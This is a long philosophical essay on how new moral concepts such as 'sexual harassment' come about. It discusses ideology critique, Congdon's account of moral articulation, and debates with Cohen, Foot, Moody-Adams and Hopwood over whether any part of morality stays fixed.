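But the owner of a sugar plantation that runs on slave labour might say that the plantation solves its problems very well. Klement, in *Functional Learning as an Ideology*, describes Jaeggi as sympathetic to interpreting ideologies in terms of the problems they address. Jaeggi could reply that these are only the owner's problems, and that a society that won't listen to the people it enslaves can't learn from what they know. This is a good reason to distrust the owner's account. Yet the owner may fully meet his own standards if they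 are bad enough, and the plantation would be no less wrong if its owners learned quickly, adjusted their methods and kept it running for centuries.

### Would people accept it if they knew why they accept it?

The people on the plantation might also have learned to describe it as the owner does. Bernard Williams proposed a check for such cases in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), which he called the critical theory test. He asks whether a disadvantaged group that believes an arrangement is just would give up that belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. In a related essay on political realism, he said that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power it is supposed to justify produced that acceptance.

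A serf may believe that God appointed his lord to rule because a priest taught him so, and the lord may have chosen the priest. This doesn't prove that the belief is false, since people can hold true beliefs for bad reasons, but it means the lord can't use the serf's agreement as evidence that his rule is just.

A belief that people learn from the powerful can pass the test. A chemistry teacher has power over her pupils, and they believe in atoms because she told them to. If they found out how chemists came to believe in atoms, and how teachers came to teach about them, they would have more reason to believe in them. Elsie's case might pass too, since at twenty she may know exactly why her father sat her at the piano and still love playing. Pete could learn why his parents were so keen on their description of him and still think he had treated his brothers badly.

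Nobody can run the test as Williams describes it. We can tell a serf about the lord and the priest, but whoever tells him will have some influence over him as well. Williams also recognised that it is hard to tell when power has produced a belief in the relevant sense, since almost everyone learns their values from people who have power over them. Values instilled by long training may also persist after a person learns how they were instilled. A woman who learns that her teachers beat her into modesty may reply that she is grateful to them. Her reply is only weak evidence for her view, because the beatings may also have shaped what she finds convincing.

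The test is better at discrediting agreement than at confirming it. It is also of little use against mistakes people make on their own. Martin, for example, believed he was devoted, but nobody with power over him had persuaded him of it.

### Beliefs that people enforce until they fit

Beliefs that people have made accurate by force are the hardest to criticise. Hopwood quotes Iris Murdoch's remark that human beings make pictures of themselves and then come to resemble them. Sometimes one group forces another to resemble the picture it has made of them.

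In an imagined fishing town, people believe that women are naturally submissive. Girls who argue in class get lower marks, and if a woman contradicts her husband in public, the shopkeeper stops giving her credit. A visitor finds that 90 percent of women give way to men in public arguments. The townspeople tell him that this is what women are like, and their description of how women in the town behave matches his count.

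The philosopher Sally Haslanger has written about this problem several times. In "But Mom, Crop-Tops Are Cute!" (2007), she asks what is wrong with an ideology that helps to make up the social world it describes, since its descriptions of that world may be true. She had explained how such beliefs sustain themselves in "On Being Objective and Being Objectified" (1993), which builds on the work of the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon. Applied to the fishing town, the reasoning she criticises goes like this:

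1. Women here regularly give way to men.
2. Conditions here are normal, so what women regularly do here shows what they are like by nature.
3. So women are submissive by nature.
4. Sensible people fit their arrangements to the nature of things.
5. So schools, shops and families should treat women as submissive.

The arrangements in the last step then produce the behaviour that the first step reports. Haslanger says the mistake is to assume that conditions are normal. The townspeople treat behaviour that their own arrangements produce as a fixed fact, and then use it to justify more of the same arrangements.

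In a later paper on generalisations, Haslanger adds that "women are submissive" can mislead even when it is accurate as a report, because hearers usually take it to mean that women are submissive because they are women. A critic who replies with statistics may lose the argument and should challenge the implied explanation instead.

Consistency can't show that the townspeople are wrong, because their beliefs support one another perfectly. But their belief that women are naturally submissive doesn't explain why the women run the harbour, bargain with the fish buyers and settle quarrels when the men go to sea for three months every winter. It doesn't explain the penalties either. John Stuart Mill pointed out in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that nobody needs to forbid women to do what they can't do by nature. If the town's women were naturally submissive, the shopkeeper wouldn't need to punish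 any for failing to submit.

Taylor writes that "Arguments from unequal endowment are proven wrong by trying it out." Comparing the two moves shows more thoroughly that the belief is wrong. Suppose the fish stocks fail and 50 families move to a city, where nobody penalises women for arguing. Five years later, only 15 of the 50 wives still give way to men in public. The families moved because the husbands needed work, so it isn't likely that only the boldest women left. Someone who thinks the penalties caused the submissiveness can explain both the winters and the change in the city. They can also explain why the townspeople got it wrong, since the townspeople saw women giving way every day. A townsman could say that the city has corrupted the women who moved, which might explain the 35 who changed but wouldn't explain the winters.

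The immanent critique is instead that the town fails by its own standards. It depends on women being able to make decisions in winter but punishes them for doing so in summer, and husbands who want sensible advice from their wives have taught them not to give any. If the men fished close to shore and came home every night, though, there would be fewer such failures, and the town might run quite smoothly with the women kept silent.

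Many of the women may agree that they are submissive by nature. Under Williams's test, the men can't cite this agreement in their favour, because the penalties helped to produce it. Some of the women would probably change their minds if they heard about the wives in the city. Others might not, but other evidence would already count against the claim about nature.

This still leaves the people who say that women *ought* to give way, whatever their nature. Taylor suggests starting from the feeling, which most people already have, that human beings matter in a special way. Those who can imagine treating everyone as an equal usually find it hard to deny that this would be good if it were possible, so opponents have to explain why it isn't. They may say that women are weaker, or that the order of the cosmos assigns them a different role, and critics can examine these claims one at a time. Taylor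 doesn't promise that critics will always win. He discusses communities in which a family's honour may require men to kill a female relative, and he admits that it may be virtually impossible to argue people into seeing their own society as one among many. He thinks the difficulty of taking this step doesn't make it any less rational.

### When the evidence comes too late

In the fishing town, critics could compare women who lived under the belief with women who had escaped it. Gehrman worries about new moral concepts that critics can't test this way until people have already reorganised their lives around those concepts.

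Gehrman's example is same-sex marriage. She sets aside people who think marriage must be between a man and a woman, and considers critics who think marriage itself is patriarchal and that extending it to gay couples extends the harm. Supporters might hope instead that same-sex couples will make marriage less patriarchal, perhaps for everyone. Gehrman argues that nobody can know which will happen until people have married and tried to make their marriages work. If the critics turn out to be right, it will be too late to undo the change. She notes sadly that a married man may now have to decide whether to leave when he can't prove abuse and his husband might try to take the children.

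Gehrman accepts that trying out a new idea of the good enables people to criticise it. But she asks whether this gives them any confidence that they are making progress, or only a clearer view of the mess they are in.

Replying to Gehrman, Congdon says that his view leaves plenty of room for these problems, since people remake the world to fit distorted moral concepts as well as sound ones. So he agrees that an articulation can do lasting damage before anyone recognises it as a mistake.

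Gehrman's objection is strongest where the change also affects the people who will judge it. After twenty years, most married gay couples might say they are glad they could marry, but they might have come to want what marriage offers because they married. Taylor's method requires a rival with a record of its own, but nobody could compare these couples with couples in a society that had replaced marriage with something better, because nobody would have built that society.

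People do have some evidence beforehand, however. They could have asked how unmarried gay couples divided money and housework, and whether marriage had become more equal for straight couples after earlier reforms. Other countries could also watch what happened in the Netherlands, which allowed same-sex couples to marry in 2001, though a decade or two may be too short to show the effect on marriage as an institution.

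It makes sense to demand more of this evidence when a change will be hard to reverse, and to leave people free to live in other ways in case the change goes wrong. But waiting can also do irreversible harm. If a man is dying in a hospital that admits only relatives, his partner of thirty years can't visit him, and evidence about how marriage affects gay couples will come too late for them if it takes another twenty years to gather.

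## New moral concepts and the wrongs they name

Some new moral concepts have been around long enough for people to see how they turned out. One of Congdon's main examples, "sexual harassment", is about fifty years old. Unlike Ruth, the women who coined the term found that no existing word fit.

### How the term came about

In the mid-1970s the journalist Lin Farley taught a class on women and work at Cornell University. She held a *consciousness-raising* session, a meeting where women compared experiences that each might have thought were hers alone. The Day's *Who coined the term 'sexual harassment'?* reports that every student had already lost a job, or had to leave one, after turning down a boss's advances.

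Carmita Wood came to Farley in 1975. She was 44, had four children, and had worked as an administrative assistant to a celebrated physicist at Cornell. Wood said he had kissed and groped her for years, the journalist Erin Blakemore reports. According to Alexander Street's *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*, Wood resigned because she had become physically ill, then failed to get unemployment compensation. An official who had no word for what had happened to her could think she had simply chosen to leave.

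The group around Farley considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job". Mac, drawing on Brownmiller's memoir, says they preferred "sexual harassment" because it better captured "a whole range of subtle and unsubtle persistent behaviors". Coercion suggests a threat and intimidation suggests fear, but a man who comments on his secretary's legs every morning may not threaten or frighten her. Each remark alone might seem too trivial to complain about. "Harassment" fits his behavior because people already used the word for wearing someone down by repetition.

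The new term didn't replace the others at once. *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné 1975), a press release of 3 April, was one of the first printed texts to use it, though the title still has "exploitation". *Enter at Your Own Risk*, the introduction to a history of the movement, dates the coinage to March 1975, while the radio station CapRadio dates it to Farley's testimony that April before the New York City Human Rights Commission. The group was already using the phrase, and the New York Times's coverage of the hearing probably helped spread it.

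In her 1978 book *Sexual Shakedown*, which the University of Edinburgh's *Sexual harassment* quotes, Farley defined sexual harassment as unsolicited male behaviour that "asserts a woman's sex role over her function as a worker". Unlike "coercion" and "intimidation", which group a man's acts by how he gets his way, her definition groups them by what he denies the woman, so it can cover both a grope and a remark.

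### Whether the wrong came before the word

Congdon's guiding question in *Moral Articulation* is whether people who coin new moral terms are naming moral realities that already existed "fully formed and intact". In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, he lists several surprisingly recent terms. The jurist Raphael Lemkin coined "genocide" in 1942, "sexism" dates from the 1960s, and legal scholars first used "hate speech" in the 1980s. "Racism" is a little older, but people didn't use it as a criticism until the 1930s.

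If an employer in 1890 cornered a housemaid on the stairs and let her know that she would keep her job only if she accepted his sexual advances, he wronged her, even though the term "sexual harassment" was not coined until 1975. Such demands were not rare. *Enter at Your Own Risk* traces them back to colonial America, and mentions indentured servants, enslaved women and factory workers among those who had to fend them off.

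It is harder to say whether the employer was sexually harassing her in Farley's sense. Perhaps he was, since he put her sex role above her function as a worker, whether or not anyone thought of it that way. But Farley's contrast makes most sense where people see a woman as having a standing of her own at work, and few people saw a housemaid that way in 1890. So someone could hold that the employer wronged her, but that this kind of wrong became sexual harassment only later.

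Congdon accepts part of both answers. Cathy Mason (2024), in a review also titled *Moral Articulation*, reports that he finds it odd to think that the wrongness of sexism existed undiscovered for generations. He also denies that it is merely a product of our time. In *Changing Our Nature* (2023), he allows that considerations capable of condemning the oppression of women are at least as old as the oppression itself. They concern what people need to live well, so the housemaid already had a valid complaint. But he thinks the struggle against that oppression has also changed how people understand and experience work, law, sex and marriage, and may have created new ways of living well.

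### Sensing a wrong without words for it

Congdon's account starts with *discursive breakdown*, in which an experience strikes a person as morally important but she can't say how. Mac explains that a woman insulted by her boss is in this state only if she senses the insult but can't say what it consists in, not if she fails to notice it. Good experiences can have the same effect. Gehrman recalls struggling to put into words what her first child meant to her, and struggling again with her second, whose importance both was and wasn't different from the first child's.

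Congdon disagrees with the many philosophers who treat the moral judgment, something a person could write down as a sentence, as the basic unit of moral thought. He thinks an experience can involve concepts even when the person having it can't express them. One way to make sense of this is that people can sort things they can't name. A typist may feel that her boss's hand on her shoulder belongs with his remark about her skirt, and not with his bad temper over a misspelt letter, even if she can't name what the first two have in common.

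A breakdown can end too soon if a familiar word is available. Congdon mentions Antonio in the film *Bicycle Thieves*, a poor man who loses the bicycle he needs for his job. Antonio correctly calls the injustice theft, but Congdon thinks he settles on the word too quickly, and that it keeps him from considering what else is unjust about his situation, such as exploited labour and crushing poverty. So a person can misarticulate an injustice with a word that is accurate but incomplete.

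Official vocabulary can also keep people from naming a wrong. In an earlier article, *Wronged beyond words*, Congdon discusses people whose claims to have been wronged conflict with accepted ways of speaking and knowing. He draws on the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard's idea of the *differend*, a dispute in which one side can't state its grievance in the terms that will decide the case. Suppose a benefits form offers "dismissed", "ill" and "personal reasons" as grounds for leaving a job. A woman who left because her boss kept groping her can truthfully tick "personal reasons", but the office won't learn what he did.

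### Resentment without a rule

A person may resent something before she can say what is wrong with it, and Congdon (2018) thinks such resentment can help create a new moral expectation. This is puzzling because resentment normally involves the thought that someone has broken a rule. Under what Congdon calls the *prior norm requirement*, a person can resent something only if she is convinced that it violated an expectation she already has. If this requirement always holds, resentment can only defend existing expectations.

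He answers that people can work out what they resent while resenting it, a process he calls *emotional articulation*. Suppose a clerk in 1970 would say, if asked, that remarks about a woman's figure are harmless. Then her manager starts making them to her every morning, and she gets angry, at first mostly with herself for minding. But she keeps coming back to the feeling, and she notices that he never comments on the men's bodies, and that she has stopped speaking in meetings because of how he looks at her when she does. Eventually she comes to believe that a manager should attend to women's work as he attends to men's, which she hadn't expected of anyone before. Her anger has also shifted from herself to him.

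A defender of the prior norm requirement could say that she had the expectation all along without realising it. That may be true, since she probably believed in fairness and may only have worked out what fairness required. But if her anger is the only evidence for that earlier expectation, citing the expectation doesn't explain why she got angry.

The same process can produce a bad norm. A man who resents taking orders from a woman may dwell on the feeling and conclude that women owe men deference. To distinguish his case from the clerk's, it seems better to ask what each person found by attending to the feeling than to ask whether the resentment was reasonable. Alice MacLachlan warns in *Unreasonable Resentments* (2010) that standards of reasonableness are politically charged, and that applying them may silence the people with most reason to protest. In 1970 many of the clerk's colleagues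 would have called her unreasonable. But she found out something about her manager that anyone could check, while the man found out mainly what he was used to. Asking whether others felt the same would help less, because he could have found plenty of men who did.

### Bringing something to light and helping it grow

Congdon makes the broader claim that people can reshape more than their own feelings in this way. He uses *discursive construction* to mean talk that helps make a thing what it is. Often this construction is merely causal. If an airline's computer flags a passenger as difficult, the staff may be short with him until he loses his temper. The flag has changed him, but nobody was trying to understand or help him. According to the table of contents at the bookseller Abbey's, Congdon's own case study of causal construction is Hacking's work on child abuse, in a chapter called "Is Morality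 Loopy?".

In *rational* discursive construction, people have two aims for the same object. The epistemic aim is to reveal its real features, so the construction is open to criticism if it gets them wrong. The developmental aim is to help the object mature toward flourishing. A doctor reading an X-ray has only the first aim, and a coach who tells a timid team that they are fearless may have only the second.

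Forster's Maurice and Clive have both aims. Their love exists before they can talk about it, so they can get it wrong, for instance by accepting their society's view that it is an illness. They have few words for it, so they make do with metaphors, allusions to works of art and what Congdon, quoting the novel, calls "the humblest scraps of speech". As they talk, they also try to make their love into something they can live by. Congdon says, in a sentence Mason quotes, that they "help create (and recreate) themselves and their love anew".

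*Changing Our Nature* imagines two friends trying to say what their friendship means to them. They may notice things about it that they had missed, and the conversation may bring them closer. On this view, their account can be anywhere from discerning to deluded, but more than one discerning account is possible, just as an artist's sensibility can mature in more than one direction.

A lot depends here on what counts as flourishing, as the novel shows. Clive later tells Maurice that he has changed, and marries a woman. His new account of himself makes his life much easier in the England of the time, but it may also be untrue to what he had felt. If so, it does well by one common measure of flourishing but badly by the epistemic aim. Congdon could say that a life built on self-deception isn't really flourishing. That seems right in many cases, but then we need to know whether Clive is deceiving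 himself before we can say whether he has matured.

Gehrman thinks the account should say more about action. In a case she recalls from Plato's *Republic*, a man has promised to return a friend's weapons, but the friend has since gone out of his mind. If the man really has to decide what to do, his reasoning ends in a decision, not just a judgment about promises. He has to find the right description of the good he can do now, which is to protect his friend. New words give people new descriptions to act under. Once Maurice and Clive understand themselves as lovers, they can be faithful to each other, end the affair, or grieve for a first love. They still can't marry, whatever words they use, because that would take a change in the whole society. Gehrman sees this as part of how a couple's private articulation leads to a social movement.

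Congdon welcomes the suggestion, but adds that people often specify a good while realising it, as in his example of Maurice's love letter. People become friends, artists or parents with only a dim idea of what that involves, and the idea gets clearer as they go on.

### Whether the two aims can come apart

Mason finds this appealing for emotions but asks how it could be true of values themselves. Congdon says that the epistemic and developmental aims are inseparable, and she points out how much depends on this. If they were separable, an ordinary realist could accept everything he describes as a series of steps. Applied to sexual harassment, the series might go like this:

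1. Large numbers of women take jobs under male bosses who control their pay.
2. Some of these bosses use that power to make sexual demands.
3. In the 1970s women compare their experiences, see the pattern and name it.
4. They use the name to demand new rules, and some workplaces change.
5. The rules make new wrongs possible, such as punishing a woman for filing a complaint, and people notice and name those too.

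At each step, people either change something or find something out. Using power over someone's livelihood to get sex was wrong all along, and that never changes. This account fits the history well, so Congdon needs to show what it leaves out.

*Changing Our Nature* says that an articulation changes its object directly, unlike a scientific concept such as "microbiome". Scientists began using that term widely in the late 1980s for the microbes in the human body and their genes, and they now hope to alter these microbes to improve people's health. The concept itself doesn't alter the microbes, though what scientists do with it could. By this test, much of what followed from "sexual harassment" looks like the microbiome case, since employers had to write policies and women had to file complaints. Coining the term was far from enough, as Farley herself later wrote that "The decades since have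 been disappointing", in an article that CapRadio quotes.

Congdon answers part of this well. People altered their gut bacteria by changing their diet long before anyone had heard of bacteria, but nobody can file a complaint of sexual harassment without the concept of sexual harassment. The concept is part of the act of complaining, not just what prompted it. Still, an ordinary realist can agree that new concepts make new actions possible.

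A stronger argument that new words can change values appeals to the emotions. Congdon argues that some goods and wrongs exist only because people can feel certain things. Creatures who felt no affection couldn't have friendships, and if people never felt humiliation, certain ways of wronging them wouldn't exist. If a richer vocabulary can change what people feel, as Taylor held, new words can alter those goods and wrongs.

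This is plausible, but the argument itself goes in steps, from words to feelings and from feelings to values. It shows that values can depend on words, but not that finding out and developing are inseparable. Moran's account suggests that even the emotional part may go in steps. A woman is ashamed of what her boss did to her, then learns that it has happened to everyone else in the room. Her shame gives way to anger because she now believes something new.

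The best candidates for inseparability are activities in which finding out about a good is already a way of having it. When two friends talk honestly about their friendship, the honesty is part of the friendship. Respect might work similarly. Suppose managers who have never asked their typists anything meet with them to discuss how managers should treat typists. The managers find out by listening, which is already a way of respecting the typists, so they couldn't finish the inquiry before the respect began.

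An ordinary realist can still say that the typists deserved a hearing before the meeting. The managers brought about respect in that office, not the typists' claim to it. Congdon's point about specifying and realising a good together has the same limit. It explains how Maurice could learn what a love letter is by writing one, but not whether writing it changes what is good or only lets him achieve a good that was already worth having.

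### Whether articulation needs a new concept

Mac asks what coining a concept adds. Sometimes a person can't find the right words even though they exist. Mac describes struggling to formulate a philosophical thought and then finding an author who had already put it perfectly. Wood, however, needed a word that nobody had. But learning a word may affect a person in much the same way whether or not it is new. A nurse who first heard of sexual harassment in 1985 might have changed her view of her past as much as the women in Ithaca did ten years earlier.

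Congdon replies that he does discuss people who articulate something without coining a term, such as Maurice and Clive. Another is the mother-in-law in a well-known example of Murdoch's, who comes to see her son's wife as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar. Congdon concentrates on new concepts because he wants to show that human life as a whole can change, not only the individuals who learn words that others already have.

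That explains his choice of examples, but it doesn't fully answer Mac. The phrase did little for working women in general when a few people in Ithaca first thought of it. It could have a wide effect only as people like the nurse took it up, so much of the effect Congdon credits to new concepts may come from their spread. Mac's own example, date rape, also suggests that "new" is a matter of degree. Before feminists introduced that term in the 1970s, researchers could speak of "male sex aggression in dating-courtship relationships". This was fairly accurate, but a student was unlikely to say it to her roommate, so she lacked a phrase she could use more than a way to identify what had happened.

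Mac also thinks that Congdon separates description from articulation too sharply. Congdon accepted that there are mixed cases in response to her example of "unwanted kisses". Mac also suggests that "sexual harassment" may have improved on "unwanted sexual attention" by being less about the woman's feelings, since "unwanted" describes her attitude, while "harassment" purports to describe what the man did. Similarly, a woman who says that she was hurt is claiming more than one who says that she felt hurt. If Mac is right, one of Congdon's main examples of articulation succeeded partly because it was a better description.

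He answers that the line between inner and outer moves when a whole society interprets itself, because the boss's behaviour and the woman's attitude are then both part of what it is interpreting. He adds that an articulation can have many objects, from a single feeling to a society's way of life. But Wood and her boss weren't interpreting anything together. She needed a word for something he had done before she ever spoke to Farley, and nothing the group said could change what he had done. The group could change how she felt about it, and perhaps what the next boss could get away with.

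This matters when someone rejects the term. Mac notes that some women who have received unwanted sexual attention don't call it sexual harassment. A waitress might say that her manager's remarks are just his way. If the term describes what he does, she may be mistaken, but if it articulates her experience, her refusal is some evidence that it doesn't fit. Congdon's account allows the term to do both, but he doesn't settle in his replies how much her refusal should count.

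## Whether any part of morality stays fixed

Anyone who thinks the housemaid's employer wronged her in 1890 will probably add that such conduct was always wrong and always will be. They might think that if it could stop being wrong, it was never really wrong, only unpopular. This reasoning assumes what Congdon, in *Changing Our Nature*, calls the *immutability thesis*, that objective moral grounds, if there are any, must rest on something history cannot alter.

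The idea is very old. In Sophocles' play, Antigone buries her brother against the king's orders and tells him that the laws she obeys "live forever". The English philosopher Samuel Clarke copied her speech into the margins of his book on morality, which compared moral laws to those of geometry. Some sceptics also accept the thesis, but use it to argue that morality isn't objective, since everything about how people live seems to change. Bernard Williams thought that comparing Aristotle's list of virtues with a modern one was enough to make us doubt that human nature demands one particular kind of life.

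Congdon finds the best argument for the thesis in Kant:

1. A moral requirement is objective only if it binds every rational being.
2. Rational beings could exist at any time and in any place, including on other planets.
3. So an objective requirement must rest on something that all rational beings share, whenever they live.
4. So history can't alter what it rests on.

Kant allowed particular duties to change considerably. A shopkeeper can overcharge an inexperienced customer only where there are shops and money, and nobody had to ask whether smallpox vaccination was permissible before there was a vaccine. But Kant thought the supreme principle behind these duties stays the same. Congdon calls such a view *partial historicism*, because it combines changing duties with an unchanging core. He defends *thorough historicism*, which has no such core, by rejecting the first step of Kant's argument.

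### Good for a kind of creature

Congdon builds on *Natural Goodness* (2001) by the philosopher Philippa Foot. Foot belongs to a tradition called Aristotelian naturalism, which bases ethics on what human beings need to live well. She starts with plants and nonhuman animals. We can call an ox good because it is strong enough to pull our plough, but this depends on what we want from it. We can also say that an oak has good roots, meaning that they do what an oak's roots need to do, though the same roots might be bad for a cactus. This judgment depends on the oak's *life-form*, the way its kind typically lives and flourishes, and not on what we want.

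Foot thinks judgments about human action work in the same way, and promising is one of her main examples. Human beings need to rely on one another in the future. Parents, for example, may need to know that someone will look after their children if they die. Foot points out that things "would be different if human beings were different" and could control other people's future behaviour with some device. But they have no such power, just as wolves can't hunt alone like tigers and so have to cooperate. So it is normally bad to break a promise, and no one can change this by deciding not to care.

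This gives Congdon his alternative to Kant. A moral requirement can be objective if it holds for everyone who shares a life-form, even if it doesn't hold for every rational being. Life-forms also change. Foot says that truths about a species are truths about it at a given time in history and need only be fairly stable.

Congdon then adds that human beings partly articulate their own life-form. He concludes that "Being human is a condition we articulate," since words help to shape experiences such as humiliation, resentment and closeness to the people one loves. Taylor calls such features of our life-form *metabiological*, meaning that nobody could fully understand them without feelings and values. Congdon's claim does not cover purely biological features such as our gut microbes.

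This second step is much bolder than the first. Human nature could evolve, as wolves evolved into dogs, without anyone trying to say what it means to be human. Congdon thinks it can also change because people find new words, perhaps within a few generations. Someone could accept everything Foot says about promises and evolution and still doubt that new words can change human nature.

Other Aristotelians want to keep a core of morality fixed. John Hacker-Wright argues that people can't help seeing themselves as agents who act for reasons. He says children become such agents only if someone raises them patiently and takes risks for them, so people will always need virtues such as courage and temperance. Congdon replies that human agency is itself a product of evolution, just as an eagle's eyesight is, and that readers find Hacker-Wright's examples convincing partly because of their own upbringing.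 The first reply shows that the need for courage isn't eternal, but that need may still last as long as there are children to raise. The second reply is weaker, since people also learn arithmetic from their upbringing, and that is no reason to doubt arithmetic.

### Old concepts, badly applied

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams thinks people have always had access to the concepts they needed to condemn the oppression of women, including justice, equality and dignity, but for most of history they misinterpreted these concepts or failed to act on them. On her view, a social revolution "does not (indeed cannot) teach anything fundamentally new about morality".

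This explains why we can blame people in the past. A gentleman in 1890 knew what it was to insult someone's dignity, and would have been furious if anyone had treated his daughter as he treated the housemaid, so he didn't need a new concept to see that he was wronging the housemaid.

But it can be hard to tell whether people misapplied a concept or had a different one. Suppose that for centuries people use "dignity" for something that bishops and dukes have and ploughmen lack. Moody-Adams could say that these people had our concept of dignity and were wrong to leave out ploughmen. Alternatively, "dignity" might have meant rank to them, which ploughmen really did lack, and their descendants might have turned it into a new concept. The gentleman's anger about his daughter fits either account.

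The Hegel scholar Robert Pippin finds it "highly implausible" that anyone discovered a moral fact about women that had lain hidden for thousands of years. Congdon answers that it may not simply have lain hidden, since people who benefited from women's subordination had reason to suppress it. He thinks Pippin and Moody-Adams both take the immutability thesis for granted. Pippin rejects moral facts because he thinks they would have to stand outside history. Moody-Adams places the basic concepts outside history because she worries that moral criticism would otherwise have no firm basis.

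Congdon answers this worry well by arguing that immutability adds nothing to the authority of a moral claim. Suppose two people from different cultures agree, correctly, that children need affection. Telling them that children will still need it in a million years gives them no further reason to hug a crying child today. Congdon seems right about claims people make on each other now, but a fixed standard might still matter for comparing one age with another.

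### Cohen on facts and principles

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued for something fixed in morality without relying on God or on Kant's definition of objectivity. He first set out the argument in "Facts and Principles" (2003), and its main target was John Rawls, who thought that basic principles of justice depend partly on general facts about human life. By a *principle*, Cohen means a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do. By a *fact*, he means any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets out three premises and a conclusion:

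1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. That explanation always involves a more basic principle, which one would still accept if the fact were false.
3. The series of more basic principles doesn't go on forever. It soon reaches a principle that doesn't rest on any fact.
4. So every principle that rests on a fact also rests on a principle that does not.

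Cohen's first example, which Rossi (2015), in *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*, reproduces, is also about promising. We should keep our promises because people can pursue their projects only if others keep promises to them. But why does that fact matter? Cohen's answer is that we should help people to pursue their projects. If everyone had a device like the one Foot imagines, people might no longer need promises, but we should still help them to pursue their projects. (That might be a reason not to use the device on them.)

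Now take a headmaster who reads out everyone's exam marks at assembly, from the highest to the lowest. Suppose that in 1920 the pupils thought nothing of it, but that today those at the bottom would feel humiliated. The argument would go like this:

- *Principle:* the headmaster shouldn't read out the marks.
- *Fact:* reading them out humiliates some of the pupils.
- *More basic principle:* do not humiliate people.

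The more basic principle, "Do not humiliate people", would still be true if pupils stopped minding about their marks. Perhaps, then, when new words change what people find humiliating, they change only the facts. The principle would have been true in 1920 too, although the headmaster could have read out the marks then without breaking it.

Cohen could accept Congdon's point that some wrongs exist only because people can feel humiliated, since a principle can be true even when there is nothing for it to apply to. Thomas Pogge distinguishes facts that a principle mentions from facts that must hold for it to apply. "Do not humiliate people" mentions humiliation, and it applies only if there are people who can be humiliated. The political philosopher David Miller argued that a principle does rest on such facts, because it couldn't be true without them. Cohen replied that being able to do something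 is no more a reason to do it than to avoid it. By this reasoning, we can't infer from the fact that people can feel humiliation whether to spare them or to humiliate them as often as we can.

"Do not humiliate people" may not be the most basic principle either. Perhaps humiliation is wrong because it destroys people's confidence, and so the principle rests on a further one about confidence. Ypi (2012) doubts that this series of principles has to end, and compares Cohen's argument to Plato's theory of Forms. Plato explained what all large things have in common by positing a further thing, Largeness. His critics asked what Largeness and the large things have in common. The answer seems to require yet another Largeness, and so on. Cohen thought it implausible that anyone's moral beliefs include infinitely many principles.

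If the series does end, it might end in something uninformative. We can always combine a fact and a principle into a single conditional, such as "If reading out the marks humiliates pupils, don't read them out." This doesn't depend on whether reading out the marks humiliates anyone, but Kofman (2012), in *How Insensitive*, objects that such conditionals are trivial and explain nothing. "Do not humiliate people" does better, because it also explains why we shouldn't laugh at a stammer. Rossi accepts that some such principles are true and not trivial, but argues that we can't use them to judge particular political situations without the facts. The headmaster would have the same problem, since he can't learn from the principle how his pupils will feel.

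Cohen wanted his argument to be neutral about whether principles are objectively true. Applied to one person's beliefs, it shows only that some of her principles don't rest on facts. For a duellist, one such principle might be that a man should humiliate his enemies. But Bertram points out that people who accept the argument and also believe in moral objectivity seem committed to moral truths that don't depend on how the world happens to be, including its history. Cohen's argument and moral objectivity together therefore lead to the immutability thesis. Congdon believes in moral objectivity, so he has to reject one of Cohen's premises.

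Congdon's best option is the second. Cohen challenges doubters to explain, without bringing in a more basic principle, why a fact supports a principle. Congdon could say that people's need for trust makes it bad to break promises, just as an oak's need for water makes shallow roots bad for it. The connection between what a creature needs and what is good for it isn't a principle in Cohen's sense, because it doesn't tell anyone what to do. Congdon calls the claim that the two are connected *grammatical*, meaning that it is about how certain concepts fit together. He admits that this connection never changes, but he thinks "Be the sort of creature you are" is empty advice until someone says what sort of creature that is.

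Cohen could reply that nobody expects an oak to act on reasons. Suppose Anna has promised to drive a neighbour to the airport, and learns that human beings need to trust each other. She may still ask why that gives her a reason to keep her promise. If the grammatical claim answers her question, it guides action after all and looks very much like a fixed principle. If it doesn't, nobody has yet explained why the fact supports keeping the promise. Foot would say that a person who sees what promises do for human beings and still sees no reason to keep one is reasoning badly. Even if that is true, Cohen would ask whether it will always be true.

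Even if some principles are fixed, people may need a lot of history to find them. Cohen admitted that it is bewildering to ask what principles would hold for beings like human adults who lived for only 24 hours. Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, argues that we understand justice better when we take some facts about human life for granted, and that we justify general principles partly by our judgments about particular cases. Tom Hurka, commenting on Mandle's post, replies that what explains a truth may differ from how people discover it. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but people discovered the law of gravity by watching things fall. Similarly, people might have needed centuries of humiliating one another to learn that it is wrong. So much of the history Congdon describes could have happened just as he says without any basic principle changing.

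### Judging changes in human nature

Mark Hopwood also doubts that Congdon's grammatical claim is as harmless as it looks. In the forum Syndicate, he imagines that some human beings, but not others, become able to read minds, control other people's wills or avoid the effects of old age. The two groups would have to decide what they owed each other. In that situation, "Be the kind of creature you are" could be a battle cry rather than a remark about how concepts fit together.

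He also asks how anyone could say that a change in human nature was for the better or the worse. People bred dogs from wolves, and a life on the sofa that would make a wolf miserable may suit a lapdog. Suppose a ruling caste bred some people in the same way, until their descendants were happy only when serving and became ill if freed. By the standards of their new life-form, service would be good for them. Congdon can say that the breeders wronged the first generations, who still needed freedom. But to say that the descendants have worse lives than their ancestors, he seems to need a standard that applies to both.

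Hopwood thinks Iris Murdoch's idea of the Good can provide a fixed point for morality. Murdoch held that the Good is transcendent, indefinable and "sovereign" over all other concepts, including the concept of the human. It is more like a perfection than a rule, and people can keep moving towards it without ever reaching it. Hopwood argues that Congdon should therefore give up Aristotle for Murdoch's kind of Platonism, which he thinks would better suit Congdon's interest in history.

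Congdon replies that Hopwood faces a dilemma. On Murdoch's account of the Good, people must keep striving and never assume that they have other people "taped". If this is an ethical demand that never changes, then Hopwood's own view has an unchanging core. If it only describes the form that moral effort takes, then Hopwood is relying on the same distinction between grammatical and substantive claims that he criticised.

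Congdon admits he is torn, because he agrees that philosophers often claim to be neutral when they aren't. He therefore makes the grammatical claim even thinner, holding only that a person always pursues the good as a member of some kind, without specifying which. Someone could take that kind to be all of humanity, a single race, or even himself alone. Congdon takes it to be humanity, and he accepts that this is already an ethical commitment.

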